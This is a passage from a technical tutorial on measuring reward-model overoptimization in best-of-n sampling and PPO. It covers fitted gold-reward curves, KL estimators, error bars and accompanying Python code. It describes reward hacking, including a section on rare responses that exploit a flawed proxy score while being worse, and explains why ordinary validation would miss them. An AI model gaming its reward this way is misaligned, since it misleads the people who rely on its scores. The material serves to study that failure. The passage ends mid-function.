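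The RL code needs a different test, because best-of-n cannot reach the same KL as RL. Aouad and colleagues use exponential tilting as an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Tilting multiplies each response's probability by exp(λ × proxy score) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If proxy scores are standard normal, tilting raises their mean by λ at a KL of λ²/2. The gold gain is then ρλ = √2 ρd, which is exactly linear in d. For ρ = 0.7, fitting the RL form should return α = 0.99 and β = 0.

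### A small share of responses that fools the proxy

Suppose that 1% of responses exploit a flaw in the proxy. These responses get a higher proxy score than any ordinary response, but their gold score is 1 standard deviation below the ordinary average. Ordinary responses still have Gaussian scores with ρ = 0.7. The numbers are illustrative and don't model any particular proxy.

A set of n responses contains no exploits with probability 0.99ⁿ, in which case the winner is an ordinary response. Otherwise an exploit wins. The mean gold reward is therefore

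0.99ⁿ · 0.7 m(n) − (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

which comes to 0.65, 0.90, 0.39 and −0.77 at n = 4, 16, 64 and 256. At n = 1 it is −0.01, so centering on the initial policy adds 0.01 to every value.

The centered curve peaks at n = 15 and falls back to zero by about n = 100. Over that range d increases only from 1.33 to 1.91, a factor of 1.4, whereas the best-of-n form returns to zero only at twice the d of its peak. The curve then levels off near −1, where a parabola would keep falling, because more sampling produces nothing worse than an exploit.

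Fitting the best-of-n form to all six values of n in the table gives α = 1.70 and β = 0.89. The fitted curve is wrong almost everywhere, despite an R² of 0.91. It peaks at n ≈ 6 and predicts a gain of 0.58 at n = 2, where the true gain is 0.38. The fitted α is also well above the ceiling of about 1.4. In a real run, such a high α would suggest a pipeline bug, but here the error comes from the formula. Fitting only the first four points, up to n = 64, does not help, since that fit predicts 0.11 at n = 256 instead of −0.76.

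Ordinary validation would probably miss these exploits. About 2% of pairs contain one, so they lower the proxy's agreement with the gold model by only 1.2 percentage points, less than the standard error of a check on 1,000 pairs. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If two proxies differ only in how gold reward is distributed among the top fraction δ of responses by proxy score, their best-of-n results can differ by at most the range of gold reward times 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. A defect in the top 1% therefore has little effect until n is in the tens, and one in the top 0.01% would probably go unnoticed throughout a student's experiment.

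### Heavy-tailed error

Gold reward can also fall without any flaw that singles out bad responses, if the proxy's errors are occasionally enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

In other words, the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Their theorem on gold reward needs somewhat more than this. The error X and the gold reward V must be independent, and V must have a finite mean. X must be subexponential, which means that for two independent errors X₁ and X₂,

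P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2 as x → ∞

so that a very large sum almost always comes from one very large error. Finally, V must have a much lighter tail than X. For some p > 1,

xᵖ · P(V > x) / P(X > x) → 0 as x → ∞

Under these conditions, the mean gold reward of responses whose proxy score exceeds a threshold returns to the overall mean as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. It happens because extreme proxy scores almost always come from extreme errors, and the errors are independent of quality. With Gaussian error, the mean gold reward above the threshold instead grows without bound if gold reward has no upper limit.

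Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n up to n = 65,536 with several error distributions. With normal error, gold reward kept rising. With error from a lognormal distribution or Student's t-distribution (a bell curve with heavier tails), gold reward peaked, usually at an n between 100 and 1,000, and then declined. With error from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is too heavy for a finite mean, gold reward never rose noticeably. They averaged only 100 trials per setting, so a student can easily get smoother curves by averaging more. In the code above, replacing the `proxy` line with `proxy = gold + rng.standard_t(3, size=(sets, n))` gives t-distributed error with 3 degrees of freedom.

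Degrees of freedom matter a great deal, because a higher number means a lighter tail. In simulations up to n = 512 with bounded gold rewards, Gui and colleagues found that gold reward clearly declined with 6 degrees of freedom or fewer. With 30, it was still rising at n = 512, although under their theory it must eventually fall. A student who stops at n = 1,000 could easily mistake an error with 30 degrees of freedom for a Gaussian one. Gui and colleagues also tested the Laplace distribution, whose tail is exactly exponential, and found that gold reward levels off without falling.

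Gui and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed, t-distributed error, the remaining gain eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/ν), where ν is the degrees of freedom. For ν = 3, each tenfold increase in n then leaves about 46% of the gain. The gold curve therefore flattens toward the initial policy's average without crossing below it, whereas both published formulas cross zero and keep falling.

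Heavy tails are also unlikely to explain the decline in most student runs. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model, and found them roughly normal. Light-tailed proxy scores make heavy-tailed errors improbable, though they don't strictly rule them out. A sample of 16,000 should also show most of the tail behavior that matters at n = 1,000. Students can check this for their own pool by plotting a histogram of its proxy scores.

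### Errors that reproduce the published curve

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the proxy scores, so its gold curve depends entirely on the mean gold reward at each proxy rank. If Q(u) is the mean gold reward of responses at quantile u of the proxy scores (u = 0.99 being the 99th percentile), then

mean gold reward at n = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

Gui and colleagues build on this known identity to prove that the gold curve cannot have more turning points than Q. Gold reward can therefore fall only if Q turns down somewhere, and how Q turns down determines the shape of the fall.

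A gentle downturn comes very close to the published best-of-n form. Let u now stand for the proxy score itself, with a standard normal distribution, and let

gold score = 0.7u − 0.2(u² − 1) + independent noise

This example is also constructed. The correlation is still 0.7, but mean gold reward now peaks at a proxy score of 1.75, so among the top 4% of responses by proxy score, those with higher scores have lower gold reward on average. A proxy that rewards length without limit might behave like this if very long answers were worse than moderately long ones.

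The rare exploits can also produce a nearly parabolic curve if some prompts are easier to exploit than others. The "mixed exploits" column below keeps the same gold loss but divides the prompts into four equal groups, in which exploits make up 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of responses. Gold reward drops sharply at a different n in each group, so the average over groups declines gradually.

| n | Gaussian error | 1% exploits | Mixed exploits | Gentle downturn |
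|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 64 | 1.64 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 256 | 1.98 | −0.76 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 2.27 | −0.99 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| Fitted α | 0.89 | 1.70 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Fitted β | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Largest error of fit | under 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.06 | under 0.01 |

With a few hundred prompts, measurement noise could hide much of the 0.06 error in the mixed case. A good fit to the best-of-n form is thus not enough to show which of at least two quite different flaws the proxy has. α also does not isolate the effect of noise, contrary to what Gao and colleagues' interpretation would suggest. It rises from 0.89 to 1.08 between the Gaussian and gentle-downturn columns, although the correlation is 0.7 in both.

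What the two flaws have in common is that the error depends on the gold reward, and Kwa and colleagues suggest this kind of dependence as the explanation for the falls that Gao and colleagues measured. The dependence need not involve a systematic preference for bad responses. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study tasks where every answer is right or wrong and both groups have normally distributed proxy scores. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, accuracy first rises with n and then falls. Wrong answers catch up at roughly

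n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) )

If the means differ by 1, this gives n ≈ 7 when the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and n ≈ 260 when they differ by 0.3. Two proxies of similar quality could therefore peak at very different n.

These examples do not explain the logarithm in the RL form. Under exponential tilting, the gold reward in the gentle-downturn example is exactly 0.99d − 0.40d², which is the best-of-n form again. PPO may not follow the same path as tilting, so the logarithm may come as much from how PPO moves the policy as from the proxy's errors.

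## Measuring and fitting the best-of-n curve

Measuring and fitting a best-of-n curve takes six steps:

1. Sample N responses to each evaluation prompt from the initial policy.
2. Score every response with the proxy and with the gold model.
3. For each prompt, estimate the expected gold score of the best-of-n winner at several values of n up to N.
4. Subtract the prompt's mean gold score over its whole pool, divide by the common standard deviation s, and average over prompts.
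5. Convert each n to d.
6. Fit gold reward = d(α − βd).

In step 4, Aouad and colleagues also measured each prompt's gain relative to its own pool mean. This gives the same average curve as using a single mean m for all prompts, but less spread between prompts, because an easy prompt's curve no longer sits above a hard prompt's at every n.

Powers of two make a good grid for n. Using every n from 1 to 256 would add no information, and half the points would lie between 128 and 256, where the estimates are noisiest.

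### Estimating every n from one pool

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton, Balaji and colleagues, 2021) gives an estimator for each point on the curve, which Gao and colleagues adopted. It takes every possible subset of n responses from a pool, finds the response with the highest proxy score in each, and averages those responses' gold scores. This makes much better use of the responses than repeatedly drawing n new ones and recording the gold score of the one with the highest proxy score, which uses up n responses for each recorded score.

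Nobody has to list the subsets. Sort the responses by proxy score, from S₁ (lowest) to S_N (highest). The response at rank i wins a subset only if the other n − 1 members all rank below it, which happens in C(i − 1, n − 1) subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimate is therefore

Σ from i = n to N of [ C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n) ] · gold(Sᵢ)

Each subset is itself a fair draw of n responses, so the average is unbiased. Here is the calculation for five invented responses, with the weight of each response at each n:

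| Proxy rank | Gold score | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 (highest) | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| **Estimate** | | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.00 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

At n = 2, for example, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.14. Gold reward rises and then falls here because the response with the highest proxy reward has a gold reward of −0.5.

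For pools larger than about 1,000, the binomial coefficients overflow ordinary floating-point numbers, so the code below avoids computing them. It starts with the top-ranked response, whose weight is n/N, and multiplies the weight at rank i by (i − n)/(i − 1) to get the weight at rank i − 1. The arrays `proxy` and `gold` have one row per prompt and one column per response, with gold scores already divided by s.

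```python
import numpy as np

def weights(N, n):
    w = np.zeros(N)
    w[-1] = n / N
    for i in range(N, n, -1):
        w[i - 2] = w[i - 1] * (i - n) / (i - 1)
    return w

ns = np.array([2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256])
N = gold.shape[1]
ranked = np.take_along_axis(gold, proxy.argsort(axis=1), axis=1)
W = np.column_stack([weights(N, n) for n in ns])
curves = ranked @ W - ranked.mean(axis=1, keepdims=True)
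```

Each row of `curves` is one prompt's gold curve, and the column means are the points to plot.

The estimator helps most at small n. If gold scores vary independently around their trend with proxy rank, the estimate for one prompt is about as precise as the average of 2N/n − 1 separate best-of-n winners. In a pool of 256, that is 31 winners at n = 16, three at n = 128 and only one at n = 256, so the right-hand end of the curve, where any decline would appear, is the noisiest part. A student can reduce this noise by sampling a pool twice as large as the largest n in the plot. With the total number of responses fixed, doubling the pool halves the number of prompts. This still lowers the variance of the last point by a third if all prompts have the same true curve, but it no longer helps once the variance between the prompts' true gains exceeds a third of the variance from response noise.

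### From n to d

The horizontal coordinate is calculated from KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, and d is the square root of KL. The last column lists values of the best-of-n form with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, as in the earlier example.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.439 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.798 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.097 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.355 | 0.72 |
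| 32 | 2.50 | 1.580 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.782 | 0.79 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 1.965 | 0.80 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.133 | 0.80 |
| 512 | 5.24 | 2.289 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.431 | 0.76 |
| 4,096 | 7.32 | 2.705 | 0.70 |
| 12,500 | 8.43 | 2.904 | 0.64 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.163 | 0.53 |

Going from 256 to 60,000 responses per prompt multiplies the sampling cost by 234 and d by only 1.5.

The formula is an upper bound on the true KL, and it overestimates it when the policy writes the same response more than once. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a policy with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. At most, best-of-n always picks the better one, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.91 at n = 1,000. With L equally likely responses, the true KL levels off near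 log L once n passes roughly L.

The size of the error depends on n times ε, where ε is the probability of the winning response under the initial policy. The formula is accurate when nε is far below 1. When nε is far above 1, the true KL is closer to log(1/ε). To cover both cases, Beirami and colleagues propose averaging this quantity over winners:

(1 − ε)ⁿ · [ log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n ] + [ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ] · log( [ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ] / ε )

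For a winner with ε = 0.05, it gives 1.20 nats at n = 8, the same as the simple formula. At n = 32 it gives 2.42 instead of 2.50, and at n = 256 it gives 3.00 instead of 4.55.

Long responses rarely repeat across samples. If the tokens of a 100-token response average 1 nat of surprisal each, the whole response has a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰. Short factual answers repeat more often. When Beirami and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, for the capital of France, the simple formula was already too high at n of about 20. Once the samples for such a prompt include the answer the proxy scores highest, best-of-n keeps selecting it as n increases, so gold reward stays constant while the plotted d keeps growing. A student could mistake this flat stretch for a real plateau.

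Gao and colleagues used the simple formula, so the main plot should use it too. The student should also count the prompts whose top-ranked response appears more than once in the pool, and repeat the fit without those prompts. If α and β barely change, the repeats are harmless. Otherwise, the longer expression gives a better horizontal axis when averaged with the same subset weights as the gold scores, but it requires the log-probability of each response under the initial policy.

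### Fitting two nearly identical terms

The best-of-n form is linear in α and β, so the fit is ordinary least squares on two columns, d and −d², without an intercept. Write S₂, S₃ and S₄ for the sums of d², d³ and d⁴ over the points, and g for the mean gold reward at each point. Then

α = ( S₄ · Σdg − S₃ · Σd²g ) / ( S₂S₄ − S₃² )

β = ( S₃ · Σdg − S₂ · Σd²g ) / ( S₂S₄ − S₃² )

Statistical packages often add an intercept unless the user turns it off. Without one, many compute R² relative to zero instead of the mean, which makes almost any rising curve look well fitted. Without an intercept, an offset of 0.1 left in the gold scores also raises α by 0.16 and β by 0.06 on the grid from n = 2 to n = 256.

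The weak point of the fit is the denominator, because S₂S₄ (1,026 on the same grid) and S₃² (979) nearly cancel. They do so because d and d² are collinear. Over such a short range of d, the two columns are almost proportional (their correlation, measured from zero, is 0.98), so it is hard to distinguish an increase in α from a decrease in β. With equal, independent errors at every point, having to estimate α as well makes the standard error of β 4.7 times as large as it would be if α were known. Extending the grid to n = 1,000 reduces the standard error of β by about 30%, because d² reaches larger values, but leaves the factor of 4.7 unchanged.

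These three curves show what collinearity does to the peak:

| α | β | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 256 | n = 1,000 | n = 60,000 | Peak at n ≈ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 55,000 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 147 |
| 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 36 |

Up to n = 256, the top and bottom curves stay within 0.1 of the middle one. But β is three times as large for the bottom curve as for the top one, and the peak moves from an n too large for any student to reach to one a student can reach in minutes.

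The most precise evidence for choosing between such curves comes from small n, where the estimator averages over many winners. Weighting all points equally is nevertheless a safer default than giving precise points more weight. With more weight on those points, the fitted decline would depend mostly on how the curve rises, and would be right only if the formula holds exactly over the whole range. A weighted fit is useful as a check, because a large disagreement between the two fits suggests that the formula does not suit the data.

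### How many prompts would reveal the decline

In the example, the drop from the peak to n = 1,000 is 0.037. If the winners' gold scores have a standard deviation of 1 and each of 100 prompts supplies one winner, each point on the curve has a standard error of 0.10, nearly three times the drop.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two models. It applies equally to two values of n:

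prompts = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (variance of the difference for one prompt) / (difference)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the two values of n use separate prompts, the variance of the difference is 1 + 1 = 2, and the formula gives about 11,400 prompts per value of n.

Using the same prompts and the same pool for both points is more efficient. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that paired comparisons of this kind can detect differences several times smaller. The gain is more modest here. With a pool of 1,000, the n = 1,000 point rests on a single response per prompt, and that response has a weight of only 0.147 in the estimate at n = 147. The variance of the difference falls from 2 to about 0.79, which still leaves 4,500 prompts. (Pairing looks better with uncentered scores, but only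 because it then also removes the differences in difficulty that centering has already removed.)

| Curve | Largest n | Drop from peak | Prompts per point, unpaired | Prompts, paired | Responses, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.8, β = 0.2 | 1,000 | 0.037 | 11,400 | 4,500 | 4.5 million |
| α = 0.8, β = 0.2 | 4,096 | 0.099 | 1,600 | 750 | 3.1 million |
| α = 0.8, β = 0.2 | 12,500 | 0.163 | 590 | 290 | 3.6 million |
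| α = 0.8, β = 0.3 | 256 | 0.192 | 430 | 200 | 50,000 |

The calculation assumes that the peak's location is known and that every prompt has the same true curve. Differences between the prompts' true curves would raise the numbers, but a standard deviation of 0.7 instead of 1 would roughly halve them.

For the first curve, the design that needs the least compute goes to an n of a few thousand and still takes 3.1 million responses, or about 170 A100 hours at the rate Coste and colleagues reported. The last row has a worse proxy, whose curve peaks at an n of about 15, and showing its decline takes less than three A100 hours. Choosing a weaker proxy saves far more compute than any refinement of the sampling, so it is the better first step for students whose curve does not turn down.

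A bend in the curve is easier to detect than a decline in gold reward. A curve can have a β clearly above zero and still be rising at the largest n, so a positive β is not evidence that gold reward fell.

### Errors that the points share

All points on the curve come from the same responses, so their errors are correlated. In the riddle example from Gao and colleagues, the same nonsensical response about a tornado is selected at n = 100, 300 and 1,000. If the gold model scored that response too low, all three points would be too low. Averaging over subsets does not remove this dependence. On a grid of powers of two, the errors at neighboring points have a correlation of about 0.9 under the noise assumptions used so far.

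A curve's smoothness is therefore not evidence that it is precise. The standard errors from regression software are also wrong, usually far too small, because the software estimates noise from the points' distances to the fitted line. Points with shared errors can lie close to that line even when the whole line is in the wrong place.

Treating every response as an independent observation is a similar mistake. Miller shows that when questions come in related groups, the standard errors need to account for the grouping. On one reading-comprehension test, the corrected errors were three times the naive ones. Here, the responses to each prompt form a group. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses several paraphrases of one question, so it resamples whole questions. For a best-of-n curve, this means drawing prompts at random with replacement, keeping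 each prompt's entire pool together, and refitting the curve. The spread of the results over a few thousand repetitions gives the uncertainty.

The calculation is quick because least squares is linear in the gold scores. Fitting each prompt's own curve and averaging the coefficients gives exactly the same α and β as fitting the average curve:

```python
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
d = np.sqrt(np.log(ns) - (ns - 1) / ns)
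X = np.column_stack([d, -d**2])
coef = np.linalg.lstsq(X, curves.T, rcond=None)[0].T
alpha, beta = coef.mean(axis=0)
P = len(coef)
boot = np.array([coef[rng.integers(P, size=P)].mean(axis=0)
                 for _ in range(5000)])
```

Single-prompt coefficients vary widely and mean little individually, but their standard deviation across prompts, divided by the square root of the number of prompts, is a valid standard error for the average. Miller considers resampling unnecessary for simple averages, and α and β are simple averages of the single-prompt coefficients. The peak is a ratio of the two, so its standard error requires the resampled values in `boot`.

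Under the same assumptions as before, 100 prompts with 256 responses each give standard errors of about 0.05 for α and 0.04 for β. The two errors have a correlation of 0.97, so a report should include the correlation or a scatter plot of `boot`. Separate error bars alone would make many combinations of α and β look plausible when the data rule them out.

Resampling prompts does not measure how much the curve varies between proxies, because it keeps the proxy fixed. Coste and colleagues trained five 44-million-parameter proxies on the same clean labels, changing only the random seed. Some of the best-of-n curves declined and others did not. Validation loss did not predict which curves would decline, and the proxy with the highest loss was one of those whose curve did not. A fit to one proxy, however many prompts it uses, may therefore not hold for other proxies of the same size trained on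 the same data.

The remedy is to train each proxy with several seeds and score the same pool with all of them. With five seeds, the 95% interval for the average coefficient is the mean plus or minus 1.24 times the standard deviation between seeds. With three seeds the multiplier is 2.48, so the two extra runs are usually worthwhile. This interval omits the error from the choice of prompts, which all seeds share. To include it, the student can resample prompts for all seeds together, compute the standard error of the seed average, and combine it with the standard error between seeds by adding their squares and taking the square root. The plot should also show the individual curves, since an average of rising and falling curves may resemble none of them.

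### An interval for the peak

The fitted curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and solving the KL formula for n at that d gives the corresponding sample count. For large n, the approximation n ≈ exp(d² + 1) is close enough. At d = 2, it gives 148, while the exact value is 147.

Each resampled pair of coefficients gives its own peak. When β is zero or negative, gold reward keeps rising, so the code should record the peak at infinity. Discarding these resamples would make the interval for the peak too narrow.

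```python
a, b = boot.T
peak = np.full(len(b), np.inf)
peak[b > 0] = a[b > 0] / (2 * b[b > 0])
low, high = np.sort(peak)[[125, 4874]]
```

If more than 2.5% of the resamples have no peak, the interval's upper limit is infinite, which is a valid result.

Intervals for the peak are wide even when the coefficients look well determined. In the example with 100 prompts and 256 responses each, β is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.04, yet the 95% interval for the peak runs from n = 36 to n = 8,000. This interval covers every n whose d puts the slope α − 2βd within 1.96 standard errors of zero. Most of it lies above n = 256, the largest n sampled, so the upper limit depends entirely on the formula. It is therefore better to report "peak at n ≈ 147, 95% interval from 36 to beyond 256" than to give 8,000 as the upper limit.

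The slope at the largest sampled n is useful alongside this interval because it shows whether the data contain a peak. In the example, the slope at n = 256 is −0.05 with a standard error of about 0.12, so the curve could still be rising there. If the fitted peak lies beyond the largest n, only the interval's lower limit is worth reporting, as in "no peak up to n = 256; if the best-of-n form holds, the peak lies above n = 90".

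The highest plotted point is also an unreliable estimate of the peak. In the example, gold reward stays within 0.02 of its maximum from n = 64 to n = 512, so small errors determine which point is highest. The height of that point is biased upward, because picking the largest of several noisy values favors those with positive errors. To avoid this bias, a student can choose n using half of the prompts and measure gold reward at that n on the other half.

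## Measuring and fitting the reinforcement learning curve

In a reinforcement learning run, the student trains the initial policy with PPO against the proxy and saves the weights at regular intervals. Each saved policy, called a checkpoint, answers the same held-out prompts. Its responses give an estimated KL and a mean gold reward, which form one point on the curve. Finally, the student fits the RL form, d(α − β log d), to the checkpoints of all runs that use the same kind of proxy.

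Coste and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues both used PPO with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, batches of 32 and a clipping range of 0.2 (which limits how far one update can change a token's probability). These settings are a sensible start for Pythia models. Wolf and colleagues evaluated the policy every 300 steps of a 6,000-step run, which gives 20 points. Even spacing works well because d grows roughly in proportion to steps when there is no penalty.

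KL is a better guide than step count for deciding when to stop a run. Coste and colleagues found that the policy moved more slowly when trained against their 1.3-billion-parameter proxy, so they doubled those runs from 3,000 steps to 6,000. Most of their PPO runs stayed below 150 nats, which is still far more than best-of-n can reach.

Evaluating 20 checkpoints on 500 prompts, with one response per prompt, requires 10,000 responses, or about half an hour at the generation and scoring rate Coste and colleagues reported. If gold scores have a standard deviation of 1, each checkpoint's mean score has a standard error of about 0.045. A student who has already run best-of-n can reuse the same prompts and center the scores with their pool means.

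### Estimating KL for a trained policy

A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. The log-probability of a whole response is the sum of these terms, so the log ratio of the two policies for one response is

L = Σ over tokens of [ log π(token | earlier tokens) − log π_init(token | earlier tokens) ]

The standard estimate of KL is the average of L over responses sampled from π. It is unbiased, but L can be negative for a single response, so the student should average L before taking the square root. The average can also be negative when the true KL is small.

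Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, popularized two alternatives that can never be negative. Software libraries call the plain log ratio k1 and the alternatives k2 and k3:

k2 = L²/2

k3 = L + exp(−L) − 1

The k2 estimator is biased but varies little when the policies are close. The k3 estimator is unbiased because its extra terms average zero, and these terms often cancel some of the noise in L. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) shows that this cancellation is not guaranteed and that the variance of k3 can be infinite. The paper proposes a fourth estimator, which computes the exact KL between the two policies' full next-token distributions at each token of a sampled response and sums these values. This estimator is also unbiased, and its variance is never higher than that of k1. In the paper's test, on a GPT-2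 model before and after training to write positive film reviews, it gave the most stable estimates.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, each one of two possible words. The initial policy gives both words a probability of 0.5, and the optimized policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The true KL is 36.8 nats.

| Estimator | Applied to each token, then summed | Standard deviation for one response | Applied to the whole response |
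|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 36.8 | 6.6 | 36.8 |
| k2 | 28.5 | 3.4 | 699 |
| k3 | 36.8 | 6.7 | 35.8 in practice |
| Full distributions | 36.8 | 0 | – |

The k2 estimate for whole responses is useless because it grows with the square of KL. For k3 the failure is subtler. On paper its average is right, but the term exp(−L) gets its average of 1 from responses that the optimized policy almost never writes. In any realistic sample that term is practically zero, which leaves L − 1. (The standard deviation of zero in the last row is special to this example, where every token has the same distributions. In real text the value varies with the earlier tokens.)

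Coste and colleagues used k2 for their PPO curves, but it is unclear from their formula whether they applied it to tokens or to whole responses. If they applied it to whole responses, a plotted KL of 150 corresponds to a true KL of at most √300, or about 17 nats. A student should check the published code before comparing the position of a peak with theirs.

k1 is usually precise enough for the main fit. In the example, 500 responses give a standard error of 0.3 nats on a KL of 36.8. The relative error is larger at the start of a run. When the policies are close, the variance of L is about twice the KL, so the relative error of the average over N responses is about √(2/(N·KL)). With 500 responses, that is 6% at a KL of 1 nat, 20% at 0.1 and 63% at 0.01. At 0.01, about one estimate in 18 would be negative. Differences between prompts increase these errors.

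The full-distribution estimate costs almost nothing extra, since both models compute those distributions anyway. This function returns both estimates for a batch of responses padded on the right:

```python
import torch

@torch.no_grad()
def sequence_kl(policy, initial, tokens, mask):
    # mask is 1 where the next token belongs to the response
    lp = policy(tokens).logits[:, :-1].float().log_softmax(-1)
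    lq = initial(tokens).logits[:, :-1].float().log_softmax(-1)
    full = (lp.exp() * (lp - lq)).sum(-1)
    k1 = (lp - lq).gather(-1, tokens[:, 1:, None])[..., 0]
    return (k1 * mask).sum(1), (full * mask).sum(1)
```

The mask should include the token that ends the response and exclude padding. Small batches are necessary because each model's outputs over a 50,000-token vocabulary take about 50 MB for one 256-token response in 32-bit precision.

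Two other mistakes can make the estimate wrong without raising an error. The first is sampling tokens from a different distribution than the one used to compute their log-probabilities, for example by sampling with a top-p cut-off, or at temperature 0.7 while computing log-probabilities at temperature 1. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 is unbiased only when the two distributions match. The same is true of k1. The second mistake is leaving dropout on. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so the same response gets a different log-probability each time. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) disabled it throughout for this reason in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*.

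### How units change α

Training programs often log KL as an average per token, and some code works in bits. Both choices rescale d. Suppose the new axis is d′ = c·d. Substituting d = d′/c into the RL form gives

gold reward = (d′/c)(α − β log d′ + β log c)

This is the same form with new coefficients:

α′ = (α + β log c)/c and β′ = β/c

Changing the unit does not change the curve or the policy at which it peaks. But α′ depends on both the old α and the old β, because α is the predicted gold reward at d = 1, and d = 1 is a different point on the curve in the new unit.

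| Unit of KL | c | α′ | β′ | KL at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nats per response | 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 54.6 |
| Bits per response | 1.20 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 78.8 |
| Nats per token, 100 tokens | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Nats per token, 500 tokens | 0.045 | −0.24 | 2.24 | 0.11 |

In the last row α is negative, but the curve still rises to the same height. A student who reads α as the early gain would wrongly conclude that optimization did harm from the start.

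The unit also affects Gao and colleagues' 2022 finding that they could use one α for the RL curves of all their proxies. In nats per response, a shared α means that all the curves pass through the same gold reward at a KL of 1 nat. If two proxies have α = 0.3 and β values of 0.10 and 0.08, converting to nats per token for 100-token responses changes their α values to 0.70 and 1.16. In a replication that logged KL per token, α would therefore differ between proxies, even if the data were identical.

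These conversions assume that response length stays fixed. PPO often makes responses longer, and Coste and colleagues show examples of single-proxy policies producing long, repetitive responses. If responses grow from 100 tokens to 200, averaging per token halves the late KL values relative to the early ones, and no choice of α and β can correct for this. Summing KL over tokens avoids the problem, and Huang and colleagues plot this sum averaged over responses.

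Fitting the RL form with log₁₀ d instead of the natural logarithm leaves α unchanged and multiplies β by 2.3.

### The infinite slope at the origin

The RL form has infinite slope at d = 0 because −log d grows without limit there. No real run can behave like that, because the gain can't exceed about 1.41d standard deviations. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, however, the formula breaks this ceiling only when d is below about 0.00002. The practical concern for a student is that the formula can't be relied on to describe the first few checkpoints, which also have the least certain KL.

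The slope has a stranger consequence when developers stop, retrain the proxy on fresh labels and continue. Gao and colleagues worked out what the RL form predicts for k such rounds, each covering a distance d/k, if α and β stay the same and distances add up:

gold reward = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Each round restarts on the steep part of the curve, so k rounds can reach k times the peak of one round. Gao and colleagues expect this to fail beyond some number of rounds. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, mean gold reward never exceeded zero in the third and fourth. But they had trained well past the peak in the first round, so their result is not a fair test of the formula.

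A reasonable default is to leave out checkpoints with a KL below 1 nat, then repeat the fit with cut-offs of 0.5 and 2 nats. The choice makes little difference in a long run, because checkpoints at small d have little influence on a least-squares fit. With checkpoints spaced evenly from d = 1 to d = 10, adding one at d = 0.5 with a gold score that is 0.1 too high changes α by only 0.003. If the run stops at d = 5, the same point raises α by 0.013 and β by 0.010, which is enough to move the predicted peak from a KL of 55 to 41.

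The initial policy should stay out of the regression, because the code would try to take the logarithm of zero.

```python
import numpy as np

def fit(kl, gold, floor=1.0):
    keep = kl >= floor
    d = np.sqrt(kl[keep])
    X = np.column_stack([d, -d * np.log(d)])
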